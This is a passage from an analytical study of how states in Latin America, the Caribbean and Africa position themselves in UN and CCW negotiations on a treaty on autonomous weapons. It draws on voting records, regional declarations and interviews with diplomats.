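Seven states outside the cluster munitions treaty were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons: Angola, Brazil, Finland, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Pakistan and Thailand. Angola has signed the cluster treaty but not ratified it. The habit explanation fits Brazil and Finland less well. Brazilian companies have made cluster munitions, and Brazil refused to ban them, yet it co-authored the 2026 plan for a protocol. Finland stayed out of both treaties and was also leaving the landmine treaty. Given that record, one would expect reluctance, so its readiness to negotiate probably reflects a judgement about autonomous weapons in particular.

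The Philippines and South Africa voted for the nuclear ban, belong to both treaties and want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but neither backed the 2025 paper. A state's absence from the paper's list of backers is therefore not evidence of opposition.

The First Committee's 2016 vote on whether to start negotiating the nuclear ban is a test of whether the same governments keep departing from their region's majority. According to the campaign coalition ICAN, no state in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, or South and Southeast Asia voted no, but seven abstained: Guyana, India, Mali, Morocco, Nicaragua, Pakistan and Sudan. Three of the seven (India, Mali and Nicaragua) voted no or abstained on autonomous weapons in the committee in 2023 or 2025, compared with only three of the nearly 90 states in these regions that had voted yes in 2016 (Argentina, Burundi and Niger).

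This is some of the best evidence for habit, though it rests on only six dissenters. It also doesn't show what the habit consists of. Nicaragua ratified the nuclear ban in 2018, so its earlier abstention hardly shows a settled dislike of disarmament. India and Mali had both switched to voting yes by 2025, which a fixed habit cannot explain.

Habit seems to influence states less as more is asked of them. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument, but the next month Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 that supported moving to negotiations. Some of the states missing from the second count are not CCW parties and may have seen no reason to speak. Similarly, 122 states voted for the nuclear ban, but only 75 had joined nine years later. Sweden and Switzerland voted for it but never signed.

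### The Non-Aligned Movement

If voting habits spread through groups, they most likely spread through the Non-Aligned Movement, because it is large and has asked for much the same thing since 2017. *Weaponized Artificial Intelligence & Stagnation in the CCW* (Zafonte, 2018) treats the movement as one of the main advocates of a ban, in a dispute between states that were developing the weapons and states that were not.

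The movement's texts support that view. Bode dates its first joint statement to November 2017, when it urged the CCW parties to move towards a negotiating mandate and a preventive ban. Stop Killer Robots (2020) records that in a March 2018 working paper the movement asked for a binding instrument "stipulating prohibitions and regulations", which is closer to the two-tier approach. Joint statements followed that April and August. In March 2022 Venezuela submitted another paper on the movement's behalf, calling for a binding instrument and appealing to morality and ethics. 日本時事新聞 reports that, for the November 2026 conference, the movement and other states again urged the parties to pursue a binding instrument without delay.

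The movement's members have not kept closely to these texts. In the 2023 committee vote, eleven states outside the great powers voted no or abstained. All but Israel and Turkey belong to the movement, so members made up 82 per cent of the dissenters, compared with about 64 per cent of all states outside the great powers. The resolution did not call for a treaty, so these nine governments withheld support from a text milder than what their own group was asking for.

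Members were also less likely than other states to say they were ready to negotiate. The November 2025 paper names only 15 of about 120 members, or one in eight, compared with roughly 40 per cent of non-members outside the great powers. Part of the gap is because many members are not parties to the CCW, as was true of Egypt and Indonesia when Bode wrote in 2019. Even so, it is hard to attribute the support in Geneva to the movement.

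The Philippine diplomat Hoppenbrouwers interviewed blamed the movement's inactivity in the GGE on differences among its members. This is one person's view, and the diplomat's government had helped to start a smaller group and had reason to think the larger one ineffective. But the view fits the votes, and it explains how the movement can repeat a strong demand without doing much to achieve it. India can accept a general call for a treaty that nobody is about to negotiate. It would find it much harder to accept a joint position on which weapons to prohibit, because Pakistan would help write it.

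Heraty and Kilby note that blocs sometimes avoid subjects on which their members disagree. The movement has kept autonomous weapons on its agenda and left the details to others. Human Rights Watch (2021) counted at least 20 individual states arguing for new law when the GGE discussed in September 2021 whether existing law was enough. Those national statements are better evidence of conviction than the movement's papers.

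The movement also had a chance to lead the 2026 review conference. The Eastern European Group had given up its right to nominate the president, and the parties decided in 2025 that the nominee should come from the movement (United Nations, 2026). A Swiss ambassador presided instead. Disagreement among members may not have played a part, because the job was unattractive. Reaching Critical Will (2025) noted that finding any delegation willing to take it seemed difficult, and that some states had obstructed earlier meetings on procedural grounds.

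The movement's papers may still matter to a small mission. They give a delegate without instructions a safe position, and a yes vote in New York is consistent with them.

### Where a habit comes from

A match between a state's position on autonomous weapons and its earlier disarmament votes does not show that habit is the cause, because the reasons for those votes may still apply. Most American allies stayed away from the nuclear ban because of their alliance, and India and Pakistan did so because they have nuclear weapons. Pressure from powerful states can also shape a voting record. Heraty and Kilby report that since 1983, American law has required the State Department to identify important UN votes each year and the aid agency to consider how recipients voted. A poor state's voting record may therefore partly reflect the aid it hoped to receive.

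Comparing only NATO members holds alliance membership constant. Excluding the great powers, 21 members belong to the cluster munitions treaty, and 15 of them (71 per cent) backed the 2025 paper. Of the eight that do not belong (Estonia, Finland, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Turkey), only Finland backed the paper. On these figures, a government's record on weapons treaties matters a great deal to its position, even among allies.

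But five of the eight border Russia, and Greece and Turkey have long prepared for war with each other. The fear that kept most of these states out of the cluster munitions treaty could also explain why they are wary of rules on autonomous weapons. Lithuania joined the treaty but left it in March 2025, citing the danger from Russia, so a state's record can also change when the threat does. Norway is one of the few states for which habit and threat predict different positions. It borders Russia, but it organised the cluster munitions treaty and was ready to negotiate in 2025, as its record would predict.

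Evidence from inside governments would help more than further comparisons of votes. In interviews for SIPRI, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) found that diplomats were weighing considerations they rarely mentioned in the debate, which officials would not do if they were merely repeating an old position. These findings are most persuasive for states that take an active part in the talks, since a government that has never sent anyone to Geneva could still be voting from habit.

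## Latin America and the Caribbean: broad support in a region with few wars between states

Latin American and Caribbean states were only slightly more likely than other states to vote for the December 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. According to the UN General Assembly roll call, 30 of the region's 33 states (91 per cent) voted for it, compared with 85 per cent of other UN members. If states vote for disarmament out of habit, the gap should be larger, because the region agreed to ban nuclear weapons from its territory in 1967 and the habit should be strongest there. The region stands out more for sponsoring resolutions. Twelve of its 33 states sponsored the 2025 resolution, compared with 18 of the other 160 UN members, according to the list from Stop Killer Robots, which makes the region's states about three times as likely to be sponsors.

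### The Belén Communiqué

On 23 and 24 February 2023, Costa Rica and a local organisation, FUNPADEM, held the first regional conference of governments on autonomous weapons, which produced the Belén Communiqué. Costa Rica's vice minister for multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, had told an earlier international meeting that "we cannot wait any longer" for a binding instrument, Human Rights Watch (2023) reported.

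Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* reports that 33 states endorsed the communiqué and that 29 of them took part in the conference. Thirty-three would be every state in the region, although Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* refers to "nearly every country". If Scoop's figures are right, four governments endorsed the text without attending, so endorsing it cannot have taken much effort.

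The governments declared it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control" and promised to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument containing prohibitions and regulations. This is the two-tier approach, and is clearer about legal form than any General Assembly resolution up to 2025. But the governments did not say which weapons they wanted to prohibit, and they set no deadline. They mentioned both the CCW and "other multilateral fora" without choosing a forum. Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago were open to using the General Assembly or the UN Human Rights Council.

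The communiqué's vagueness probably helped it get so many signatures. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* acknowledged that it contained no roadmap, but welcomed it for normalizing political work outside the CCW and for bringing in Caribbean states that are not parties to the convention.

The conference opened a week after the United States proposed a non-binding declaration on military AI and the Netherlands and South Korea ended their summit in The Hague with a non-binding call to action. The Just Security article, by two Human Rights Watch staff members, contrasts both with the communiqué, which it describes as much stronger. The communiqué is stronger on legal form, but a government could endorse all three, since a promise to promote negotiations does not rule out voluntary rules in the meantime.

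Several other regional bodies adopted texts that year, including, according to the ICRC, the Organization of American States, the Central American Integration System and the Central American Parliament. The same governments belong to several of these bodies, so the texts are better evidence of one repeated regional position than of separate decisions.

### The CARICOM declaration

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a bloc of fifteen mostly English-speaking members, went further. Its members' representatives met in Port of Spain and adopted a declaration on 6 September 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*. They wanted to prohibit unpredictable or uncontrollable autonomous weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, as well as any autonomous weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons", and to regulate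 the rest.

The ban on weapons that target people went further than the treaty group's Draft Protocol VI of the year before. But the CARICOM members made a looser promise to act than the states at Belén did, agreeing only to "collaborate on endeavours aimed at negotiating" a treaty.

CARICOM may have managed stricter wording because it is a smaller group of more similar states, none of which has an arms industry to protect. Another possible reason is that campaigners were more closely involved. Stop Killer Robots was a partner in the Port of Spain conference, whereas at Belén it had given presentations and lobbied from the floor.

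CARICOM's agency for crime and security hosted the meeting, and the declaration reflects the agency's focus. Members worried that criminals and terrorists would get hold of the weapons, and that police and border guards would use them. Few Caribbean governments expect a neighbour to invade, but several Caribbean countries have some of the highest murder rates in the world, and most of the guns are smuggled in. Such a government could want a treaty for its own safety, because fewer autonomous weapons in circulation would mean fewer for gangs to buy. Researchers who measure threat only by wars between states would miss this motive.

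The same threat can also make a government want new weapons. Haiti, a CARICOM member, has used explosive drones against gangs since 2025. These drones have human pilots, so they are not autonomous weapons, but their use suggests that a Caribbean government under enough pressure might reconsider its support for the ban.

### Why the region's agreement proves little

Theories based on security threats, disarmament habits and energetic diplomats all predict that the region will support a treaty on autonomous weapons. The last war between two Latin American states was a border conflict between Ecuador and Peru in 1995. The region became the first inhabited one to ban nuclear weapons with the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which all 33 of its states have joined. The Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles shared the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on disarmament, and a Costa Rican diplomat presided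 over the negotiation of the 2017 nuclear ban.

These causes are also hard to separate because each reinforces the others. A state that does not fear its neighbours can give up weapons more easily, and negotiating treaties trains diplomats who then look for another treaty to negotiate.

The history of the Treaty of Tlatelolco suggests that in Argentina and Brazil, the two largest countries of South America, the threat they posed to each other declined before the disarmament tradition took hold. They were rivals with nuclear programmes that international inspectors could not fully check, and the treaty did not take effect for either of them until 1994. By then both had returned to civilian rule, and in 1991 they had agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Mexico, which had no such rival, had led the push for the treaty from the start.

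Hoppenbrouwers suggests that nuclear-weapon-free zones could be a model for zones free of autonomous weapons. A Latin American zone would test the region's commitment much better than a communiqué, because it would restrict the members' own armies and would not need US or Russian consent. Compliance would be harder to verify than under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone, because inspectors can measure nuclear material but would have to examine a drone's software.

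### States without armies

Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, and Panama did the same after the American invasion of 1989. Both helped found the treaty group, which fits Bhila's argument about reliance on law. But Dominica, Grenada, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines have no armies either, and none sponsored the 2025 resolution. Barbados and Trinidad and Tobago, which have small defence forces, sponsored it.

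The four island states may lack the staff. Dominica did not cast a vote in December 2024. So having no army might still matter for a country with enough diplomats to act on it, but it can't fully explain the positions of even the two founders. Costa Rica sponsored the 2025 resolution and Panama did not. A year later, Panama was one of the seven states behind the protocol proposal and Costa Rica was not, though neither country's military situation had changed.

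### Brazil, Mexico, Chile and Peru

The region's larger states were slower to draft treaty text. Brazil and Chile's 2018 proposal with Austria fell between the full ban that Mexico had called for in 2016 and the political declaration that France and Germany preferred. Brazil, Chile and Mexico did not join the treaty group when it began.

By 2026 Brazil and Mexico were among the seven states proposing a protocol, but Chile was not. Chile had not sponsored the 2025 resolution either, and that was before a conservative government replaced its left-wing one in March 2026.

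Disarmament tradition explains Mexico's role well, but it would predict a larger role for Chile than for Brazil, because Chile joined the ban on cluster munitions and Brazil refused to. The reverse is true. Threat doesn't explain the difference either, since none of the three countries expects a war. Brazil and Mexico have the region's two largest populations and economies, and Brazil has long wanted a permanent seat on the Security Council. A middle power can show that it deserves such a role by leading talks on a new weapon. This motive is plausible for Brazil, but Mexico has long opposed new permanent seats, so its motive must be different.

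Peru acted less visibly. Its ambassador chaired the committee on autonomous weapons at the 2026 review conference. The two-year option there, which included a 2028 deadline and a commitment to a protocol, resembled Peru's own plan. The parties eventually adopted the deadline but not the commitment.

Peru did not sign Draft Protocol VI or sponsor the 2025 resolution, which are among the documents researchers use to identify leaders. A state that hopes to broker a compromise has some reason to avoid signing one side's text, so a count of signatures may underrate Peru's influence. Its position has also stayed steady through a series of presidents, several of whom Congress removed. Peru had called for a ban by 2020 and still supported negotiations in November 2025. A change of president evidently doesn't always change a country's policy on autonomous weapons, perhaps because most presidents never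 think about the subject and leave it to the foreign ministry.

### Venezuela, Guyana, Cuba and Nicaragua

The region does have one serious territorial dispute. Venezuela claims about two-thirds of Guyana, a much weaker country. Guyana voted for the 2024 resolution, which does not fit the idea that threatened states resist binding rules. Venezuela sponsored the 2025 resolution and Guyana did not, which does not fit the idea that the weaker side in a rivalry wants such rules most. Guyana may be relying on other protection, including the International Court of Justice, which is hearing the dispute, and its close ties to the United States.

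Venezuela and Cuba have a more powerful opponent in the United States. Like Pakistan, they may want to limit weapons that they expect to face. Both had called for a ban years before they sponsored the 2025 resolution. American warships were gathering off the Venezuelan coast that year, but they cannot be the original reason the two countries supported a ban.

Nicaragua is also hostile to Washington and once called for a ban, yet it abstained in both 2024 and 2025. It may follow Moscow and Beijing more closely than Cuba and Venezuela do. According to the United Nations, only Nicaragua, China, Iran, North Korea and Russia voted against a nuclear disarmament text in December 2025 that 147 states supported. Cuba and Venezuela, which are also friendly with Russia, did not vote against it. However, Nicaragua did vote for the paragraph on future negotiations, which would be unexpected if it were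 simply following Russia.

### Argentina before and after December 2023

Argentina is the region's best test of whether a state's position depends more on tradition or on the politics of the government in office. It helped write a draft treaty and then elected a president with very different views, Javier Milei, who succeeded Alberto Fernández on 10 December 2023.

| Date | President | What Argentina did |
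|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Fernández | Co-wrote the treaty group's first paper and Draft Protocol VI |
| February 2023 | Fernández | Attended the conference that issued the Belén Communiqué |
| November 2023 | Fernández | Neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in the First Committee |
| 2024 | Milei | Told the UN it supported negotiating a binding instrument, but did not sign the treaty group's submission |
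| 2 December 2024 | Milei | Voted for the resolution |
| November 2025 | Milei | Voted against the paragraph on future negotiations, abstained on the resolution and stayed out of the 44-state paper |
| 1 December 2025 | Milei | Abstained on the resolution |

Argentina's position clearly changed, but not until nearly two years after its change of president. Its absence from the 2024 submission is weak evidence of an earlier shift, because Uruguay did not sign either and continued to support negotiations.

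Milei was already taking an interest in the UN, so inattention does not explain the delay. In October 2024 he dismissed his foreign minister after Argentina voted against the American embargo on Cuba. The next month Argentina cast the only vote against a resolution condemning violence against women and girls, as Associated Press' *In Milei's latest drastic move, Argentina is sole UN holdout voting 'no'* (2024) reported. Argentine diplomats then had good reason to check their instructions, so their vote for the resolution on autonomous weapons less than three weeks later was probably not an oversight.

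In February 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, Argentina abstained on a resolution condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina abstains from UN vote condemning Russia* called this a notable shift for Milei, who had strongly supported Ukraine. The United States had just changed its position and put forward a rival text that blamed nobody. In October, the US Treasury agreed to a $20 billion currency swap to support the Argentine peso. A few weeks later, Argentina voted against the paragraph on negotiations in the autonomous weapons resolution, which the United States opposed for the first time that session.

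On both Ukraine and autonomous weapons, Argentina changed its position after the United States did. The timing suggests that Milei's alignment with Trump explains the changes better than his own long-held views do. But this is an inference, because the government does not seem to have given its reasons. Reaching Critical Will lists Argentine explanations of vote on at least five other disarmament texts that autumn, including those on landmines and the arms trade, but none on autonomous weapons.

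Friendship with Trump did not have this effect elsewhere. In September 2025, Argentina, Hungary, Micronesia, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Paraguay and Tonga joined the United States and Israel in voting against a declaration on a two-state solution for Israel and Palestine, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina one of 10 countries to vote against UN two-state solution*. That December, Argentina was the only one of these eight states to oppose the autonomous weapons resolution or abstain, and Tonga had sponsored it.

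The presidents of Ecuador and El Salvador, like Argentina's, were on good terms with Trump, but both countries backed the November 2025 paper in favour of negotiations. Paraguay abstained on the paragraph about negotiations but voted for the resolution. Argentina may differ because its president objects to much of the UN's work and its government also urgently needed American money. With only one such case, there is no way to tell which mattered more.

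Hoppenbrouwers expected regional declarations to make it harder for states to change their positions. The Belén communiqué did not stop Argentina from doing so, but regional opinion may have had some moderating effect, since Argentina abstained on the resolution as a whole instead of voting no with the United States. Argentina has not turned against the older Tlatelolco treaty either. In 2025 the General Assembly adopted its resolution on that treaty without a vote, though any member could have requested one. A disarmament tradition may protect treaties already in force without committing states to new ones.

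Argentina's tradition of supporting disarmament was partly the work of one government. Carlos Menem, the president who brought the country into the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1994, also wanted closer ties with the United States, which at the time wanted Argentina to give up its nuclear ambitions. Under Milei, alignment with the United States has instead drawn Argentina away from disarmament.

Argentina did not vote no in October 2026 but may have abstained, so its current position is uncertain. The country elects a president in October 2027, about a year before the GGE's report is due. If Milei loses and his successor supports a treaty again while Trump is still in office, that would be good evidence that the 2025 change depended on Milei.

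## Africa: strong group statements and few diplomats

In April 2018 the African Group, the caucus of the UN's 54 African members, told the GGE that letting machines decide who lives or dies would be "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience" (quoted in Bode). Few governments have used stronger language. Yet African delegates seldom speak in the Geneva talks. Automated Decision Research lists 25 countries that spoke at least five times at the March 2026 session, and none is African.

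Most African governments lack the sponsor lists, working papers and draft articles that show where individual Latin American governments stand, so much of the record on Africa consists of texts issued by groups of states.

### The African Group's statements

| Date | Place | Who spoke or issued the text | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Geneva | South Africa, for the African Group | Urgent negotiations on a binding instrument; a ban on weapons outside human control |
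| 2021 | Geneva | African Group | A binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations |
| April 2024 | Freetown | West African states | Urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations |
| 6 April 2026 | New York | Mali, for the African Group | Negotiations on a treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons |
| 16 April 2026 | Addis Ababa | African Union Peace and Security Council | Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in line with meaningful human control |
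| 31 August–4 September 2026 | Geneva | African parties to the CCW | Negotiations on "an instrument" based on the GGE's text |

The group's demands have not moved in a clear direction. In April 2026 it wanted a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Five months later, the members that are party to the CCW called the GGE's text "a sufficient foundation for negotiations on an instrument", although that text would leave many of these weapons legal. Different delegations made the two statements, in different cities.

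The way diplomats write these statements explains some of the inconsistency. States take turns speaking for the group. South Africa spoke in April 2018, according to the UN record of the session, and Benin spoke that August, as Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) shows. A diplomat told Bhila that the state in the chair mostly reuses the previous text. The statement that Mali's ambassador read out for the African Group (2026) in New York looks as if it was written this way. Four of its paragraph numbers occur twice and one is missing, which tends to happen when someone merges several drafts. Most of the statement concerns nuclear weapons, and only a few paragraphs near the end deal with autonomous weapons and military AI.

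Mali had voted against the General Assembly's much milder resolution in 2023. It had since changed its vote, but an ambassador who speaks for 54 states reads the group's text regardless of their own government's view.

National statements help show how widely members shared the group's 2018 view. Two years after the group condemned the weapons on behalf of 54 governments, 46 of them had still not called for a ban in their own names. Human Rights Watch's 2020 list of states calling for a ban included eight from Africa, and all but Morocco and Namibia were already among the 26 supporters that Stop Killer Robots (2018) listed in April 2018.

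Group statements can nevertheless change the totals that campaigners publish. Only three of the 42 states behind Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) were African (Lesotho, Malawi and Sierra Leone). Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reported that the number of states ready to negotiate on the GGE's text rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026, after a group of African states joined the call. Automated Decision Research counted 26 newcomers that week, and the African statement probably accounted for most of them. If the count includes every African CCW party on the basis of the group statement, it includes Burundi, which had voted against the General Assembly resolution three months earlier.

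A group statement therefore shows only that no member cared enough to block it. That is still some evidence of members' views, because a government with a strong objection could have asked for different wording. African governments can also produce firmer common positions when they have a great deal at stake. ISS Africa's *PSC Report 185* gives the 2005 Ezulwini Consensus on reforming the UN Security Council as the most prominent example. African governments were asking for seats of their own, so each government had a reason to read the text closely.

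### Freetown and the African Union

The most detailed African text comes from a conference that Sierra Leone hosted for the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) on 17 and 18 April 2024. In his opening *Keynote Address* (2024), President Julius Maada Bio called it the first African regional gathering on autonomous weapons. In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), the delegates promised to support the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations.

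Much of this wording had already appeared elsewhere. The delegates cited the Belén Communiqué, the CARICOM declaration, the African Group's 2021 statement and a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights asked for meaningful human control. They did not adopt CARICOM's ban on weapons that target people, and they named no forum or deadline. In their last commitment they endorsed "the process of working towards the emergence of a common regional position", so they evidently did not think they had one yet.

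They added a West African reason for concern. They blamed poorly regulated arms traffic for worsening the region's wars and terrorism, and feared that autonomous weapons would become easy to copy and sell to criminal networks and armed groups. This is more specific than anything in the 2018 statement and harder to explain as borrowed phrasing, although the Caribbean governments had expressed a similar fear.

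The communiqué presents the views of representatives of ECOWAS members but does not name them. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS, and they left a year later. Two of the three had opposed the 2023 resolution, so the communiqué is poor evidence of what they thought.

The African Union has been less definite. Its Peace and Security Council, a body of fifteen member states, first discussed AI in June 2024 and returned to it in 2025 and 2026. In the council's *Communiqué* (2026), adopted ten days after Mali's speech in New York, ministers supported "principles of meaningful human control" and worried about the "potential weaponization of AI", but did not mention autonomous weapons or a treaty. Most of the text is about African control of data, computing power, investment and AI in African languages. The ministers also asked officials to speed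 up work on a common African position on AI.

In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) suggested that the council give more attention to autonomous weapons, since drones have become weapons of choice in several African wars. The omission suggests that the call for a treaty has stayed with disarmament diplomats in New York and Geneva and has had little effect on AI policy at the African Union. It doesn't necessarily mean that the ministers disagreed with the African Group, because different officials prepare the two bodies' texts and most African governments see AI mainly as a development issue.

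### Sierra Leone, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt

Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, has done the most of any African state. It joined the cross-regional treaty group in 2021 and delivered a statement for eleven states that year, according to *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide to national positions. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists its foreign minister among the opening speakers at the New York consultations in May 2025. Sierra Leone also sponsored that autumn's resolution. Its civil war of 1991 to 2002, which smuggled weapons helped to sustain, gives it a reason to care about arms control. But the war cannot be the whole explanation, because Liberia had an equally destructive one and has not taken a similar part. Sierra Leone also held a seat on the UN Security Council in 2024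 and 2025, which gives a small country unusual reason to be visible.

Nigeria is the other African member of the treaty group and co-sponsored Draft Protocol VI in 2022. It has fought jihadist insurgents in its north-east since 2009.

South Africa warned the CCW's review conference in December 2021 against an instrument "of a political nature only". It has a substantial arms industry and no hostile neighbour of comparable strength. Its wish for a treaty fits its record of giving up its own nuclear weapons, and its insistence on staying in the CCW also fits, because it has spent three decades building a reputation in such forums. It did not join the treaty group or the seven states, none of them African, that proposed a protocol in 2026.

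Egypt was the third country to advocate a ban. At the 2014 expert meeting, it wanted a binding instrument that would prohibit developing and manufacturing the weapons and regulate systems that already existed. Egypt had signed the CCW but not ratified it, which limits the burden its position places on it, since it could ask the parties for a protocol to a convention it had not joined.

### One diplomat for all disarmament

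Bhila's study of small states in the talks is the best evidence of how a state can join a group statement and still have no one in the room. He interviewed ten diplomats in Geneva between May and December 2023, all of whom worked alone on disarmament. Four represented African states with populations of under 15 million, one of which was in conflict. Three others were from Asia, two from Latin America and one from the Middle East. Bhila also observed GGE sessions from 2022, watched recordings going back to 2017, and sorted his notes and the interviews by theme.

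The diplomats often had no national policy to apply. The United States and Britain have written rules on military AI, so their delegates know what to defend. Delegates from states without such rules have to decide what would be useful at the time. They also have to learn the subject alone and then persuade officials at home that it matters. One diplomat said that other delegations brought eight experts, while some governments, whose capitals are a twelve- to fourteen-hour flight away, could not send even one.

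Workload came up as a problem in all ten interviews. A delegate from an arms-producing country once asked one of the diplomats which paragraph of the GGE's report they were covering, assuming that every delegation divided the work. The diplomat was reading the whole report alone, and might have had another meeting at the same time.

Governments also had other priorities. Three diplomats said that "bread and butter" issues such as debt, terrorism and development came first. Another said that their government associated disarmament with nuclear weapons, and that autonomous weapons seemed "far-fetched".

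Bhila interviewed only four African diplomats, too few to represent 54 governments. Because he promised them anonymity, nobody can compare what they told him with how their countries voted. Everyone he interviewed worked alone, so the study cannot show how much more a second diplomat would achieve. Overworked delegates may also blame their capitals for choices that were partly their own. Still, the accounts agree with each other, and outside evidence supports them. Bode quotes a 2016 finding by Article 36 that the poorer a country is, the less likely it is to attend a disarmament meeting, speak there or hold a formal role.

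In a 2023 interview with RSIL, Bhila said that Zimbabwe had twelve people in Geneva to follow about 560 UN treaties on subjects from human rights to the environment. He said some African missions could send only interns to the GGE, and others sent nobody. The report under discussion was available only in English, although by his count 29 African states are French-speaking. He also accused heavily armed states of letting meetings run into the night so that small delegations would leave. At the session he had just watched, a late draft dropped language on bias that Latin American and Caribbean states had wanted. Meetings normally run late when diplomats need consensus, so the intention is hard to prove, but a mission with one delegate loses influence whether or not the delay is deliberate.

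### What a lack of staff can explain

Bhila told RSIL that 17 African states had spoken in the GGE at least once since 2017, and that 26 had joined or signed the CCW. If all 17 were among the 26, about two-thirds of the African states with a formal link to the convention had spoken, and 28 of the 37 silent states had no such link. Botswana, Ethiopia, Ghana and Kenya were among the states outside the convention. Being outside the CCW may therefore explain more of Africa's silence than tired delegates do. However, a state outside it can attend as an observer, and a government short of lawyers is also slow to join treaties.

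Foreign money fills some of the gap. Ten delegates attended the GGE in August 2026 on grants from Australia, China, Germany, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Slovenia, according to a machine-made transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair hoped they would persuade their governments to join the convention, so they probably came from states outside it. The donors disagree about a treaty, so the grants are less likely to buy support for one side.

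A shortage of diplomats can explain why a state says nothing, but not why it favours or opposes a treaty. Botswana stayed away from the early Geneva meetings but still gave the General Assembly its view. Sierra Leone sponsored the 2025 resolution and Burundi voted against it, though both are very poor. A delegate without instructions may copy the African Group's position, but that doesn't explain why the group holds it. The states that write the group's statements include South Africa, which has plenty of expertise.

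A missing vote can be hard to interpret. Ten African states backed the 2025 resolution but cast no vote on its paragraph about negotiations. The committee votes on disputed paragraphs just before it votes on the whole text, so these delegates either arrived between the two votes or chose not to vote on the paragraph. Kenya, one of the ten, has an experienced diplomatic service and may have wanted to support the resolution without taking a side on the paragraph that mattered most to the resolution's opponents.

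### Waiting for partners

Some small states keep quiet because they depend on others. When Bhila asked one delegate for a view during a GGE session, the delegate said the delegation had its thoughts but was "waiting to see what our partners think". Bhila took the partners to be China and Russia. In some interviews he learned that developing states drop an issue in the talks on autonomous weapons in return for support in forums on trade and development, where they have more to gain.

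He does not name the delegate's country or describe a particular bargain, so it is unclear how common this is in Africa. His examples concern points that states did not raise, and a state can please a partner by staying silent on a point while still voting yes with other states in New York. If dependence also decided votes, Russia's closest African partners should vote no or abstain.

That prediction seems to fit Mali, which voted no in 2023, but not Eritrea. Russian mercenaries had been fighting for Mali's military government since late 2021, and in February 2023 Mali and Eritrea were among the six states that joined Russia in voting against a General Assembly resolution on peace in Ukraine. But that autumn Eritrea neither opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons nor abstained.

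Niger fits less well. It voted no in November 2023, a few months after a coup, when its new rulers were looking for Russian help, so the vote may have been a gesture to Moscow. Russian military instructors arrived in April 2024, and in 2025 Niger voted yes. Mali also changed to yes while Russian forces were still in the country and Russia was still voting no. The Central African Republic, whose president has relied on Russian fighters since 2018, voted for the resolution in December 2024.

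A vote on Ukraine in February 2025 allows a wider test. Eight African states (Burkina Faso, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Mali, Niger and Sudan) voted with Russia against a resolution that Ukraine and European states had proposed. Of the eight, only Burundi abstained or voted no when autonomous weapons talks came to a vote that November. It has no known Russian force on its territory. The United States also sided with Russia in both votes, so Burundi could have been following either country or neither. It does not seem to have explained its position.

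American influence was no more visible. Egypt receives about $1.3 billion a year in US military aid, but when the United States turned against the resolution in 2025, Egypt did not vote no or abstain. Partners may well affect what African delegates are willing to say in Geneva, but the votes give little sign that Russia or the United States can tell them how to vote on autonomous weapons.

### Wars at home

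African countries' positions suggest that danger alone does not make governments resist limits on weapons. Nigeria, Somalia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have all been fighting wars on their own territory, yet none of them voted no or abstained in the committee in 2023 or 2025. By 2020, Algeria and Morocco, which have a long and expensive military rivalry, had both called for a ban.

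In Africa too, a state's chance of getting autonomous weapons doesn't predict whether it supports binding rules. Bhila told RSIL that few African states had ambitions to develop or use the weapons, and named South Africa, Nigeria and Egypt as the possible exceptions. All three want binding rules. Nigeria is the hardest case for the argument that threatened states resist a treaty if they expect to have the weapons, because it is fighting a war, buys armed drones and helped write a draft protocol.

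Nigeria might think differently from Finland or Israel for a military reason. A weapon that finds its own targets is most useful against tanks, radars and aircraft, which are easy to distinguish from other objects. Insurgents dress like civilians and live among them, so a government fighting them gains less from letting a weapon decide what to attack. Nigeria could also keep remotely piloted drones under Draft Protocol VI, which required human control but did not ban drones as such.

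Defenders of the threat explanation can reply that African governments support a treaty because they feel threatened and may expect to be the targets. Bhila points to the foreign powers that have used drones against militants in Africa, and to Libya, where the Kargu-2 appeared in 2020. But in Libya, Turkey was supplying the recognised government in Tripoli, and the drones were attacking that government's opponents. A government that can buy such help may think a treaty would leave it worse off.

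Fear of armed groups is a better supported explanation, because West African delegates expressed it themselves in Freetown. Bhila makes the same argument, saying that someone need only install AI on an existing drone. A treaty would not bind insurgents, but it could require governments to control exports and stockpiles, as the binding ECOWAS convention of 2006 does for small arms. On this view, a state with a weak army and porous borders has good reason to want fewer of these weapons made.

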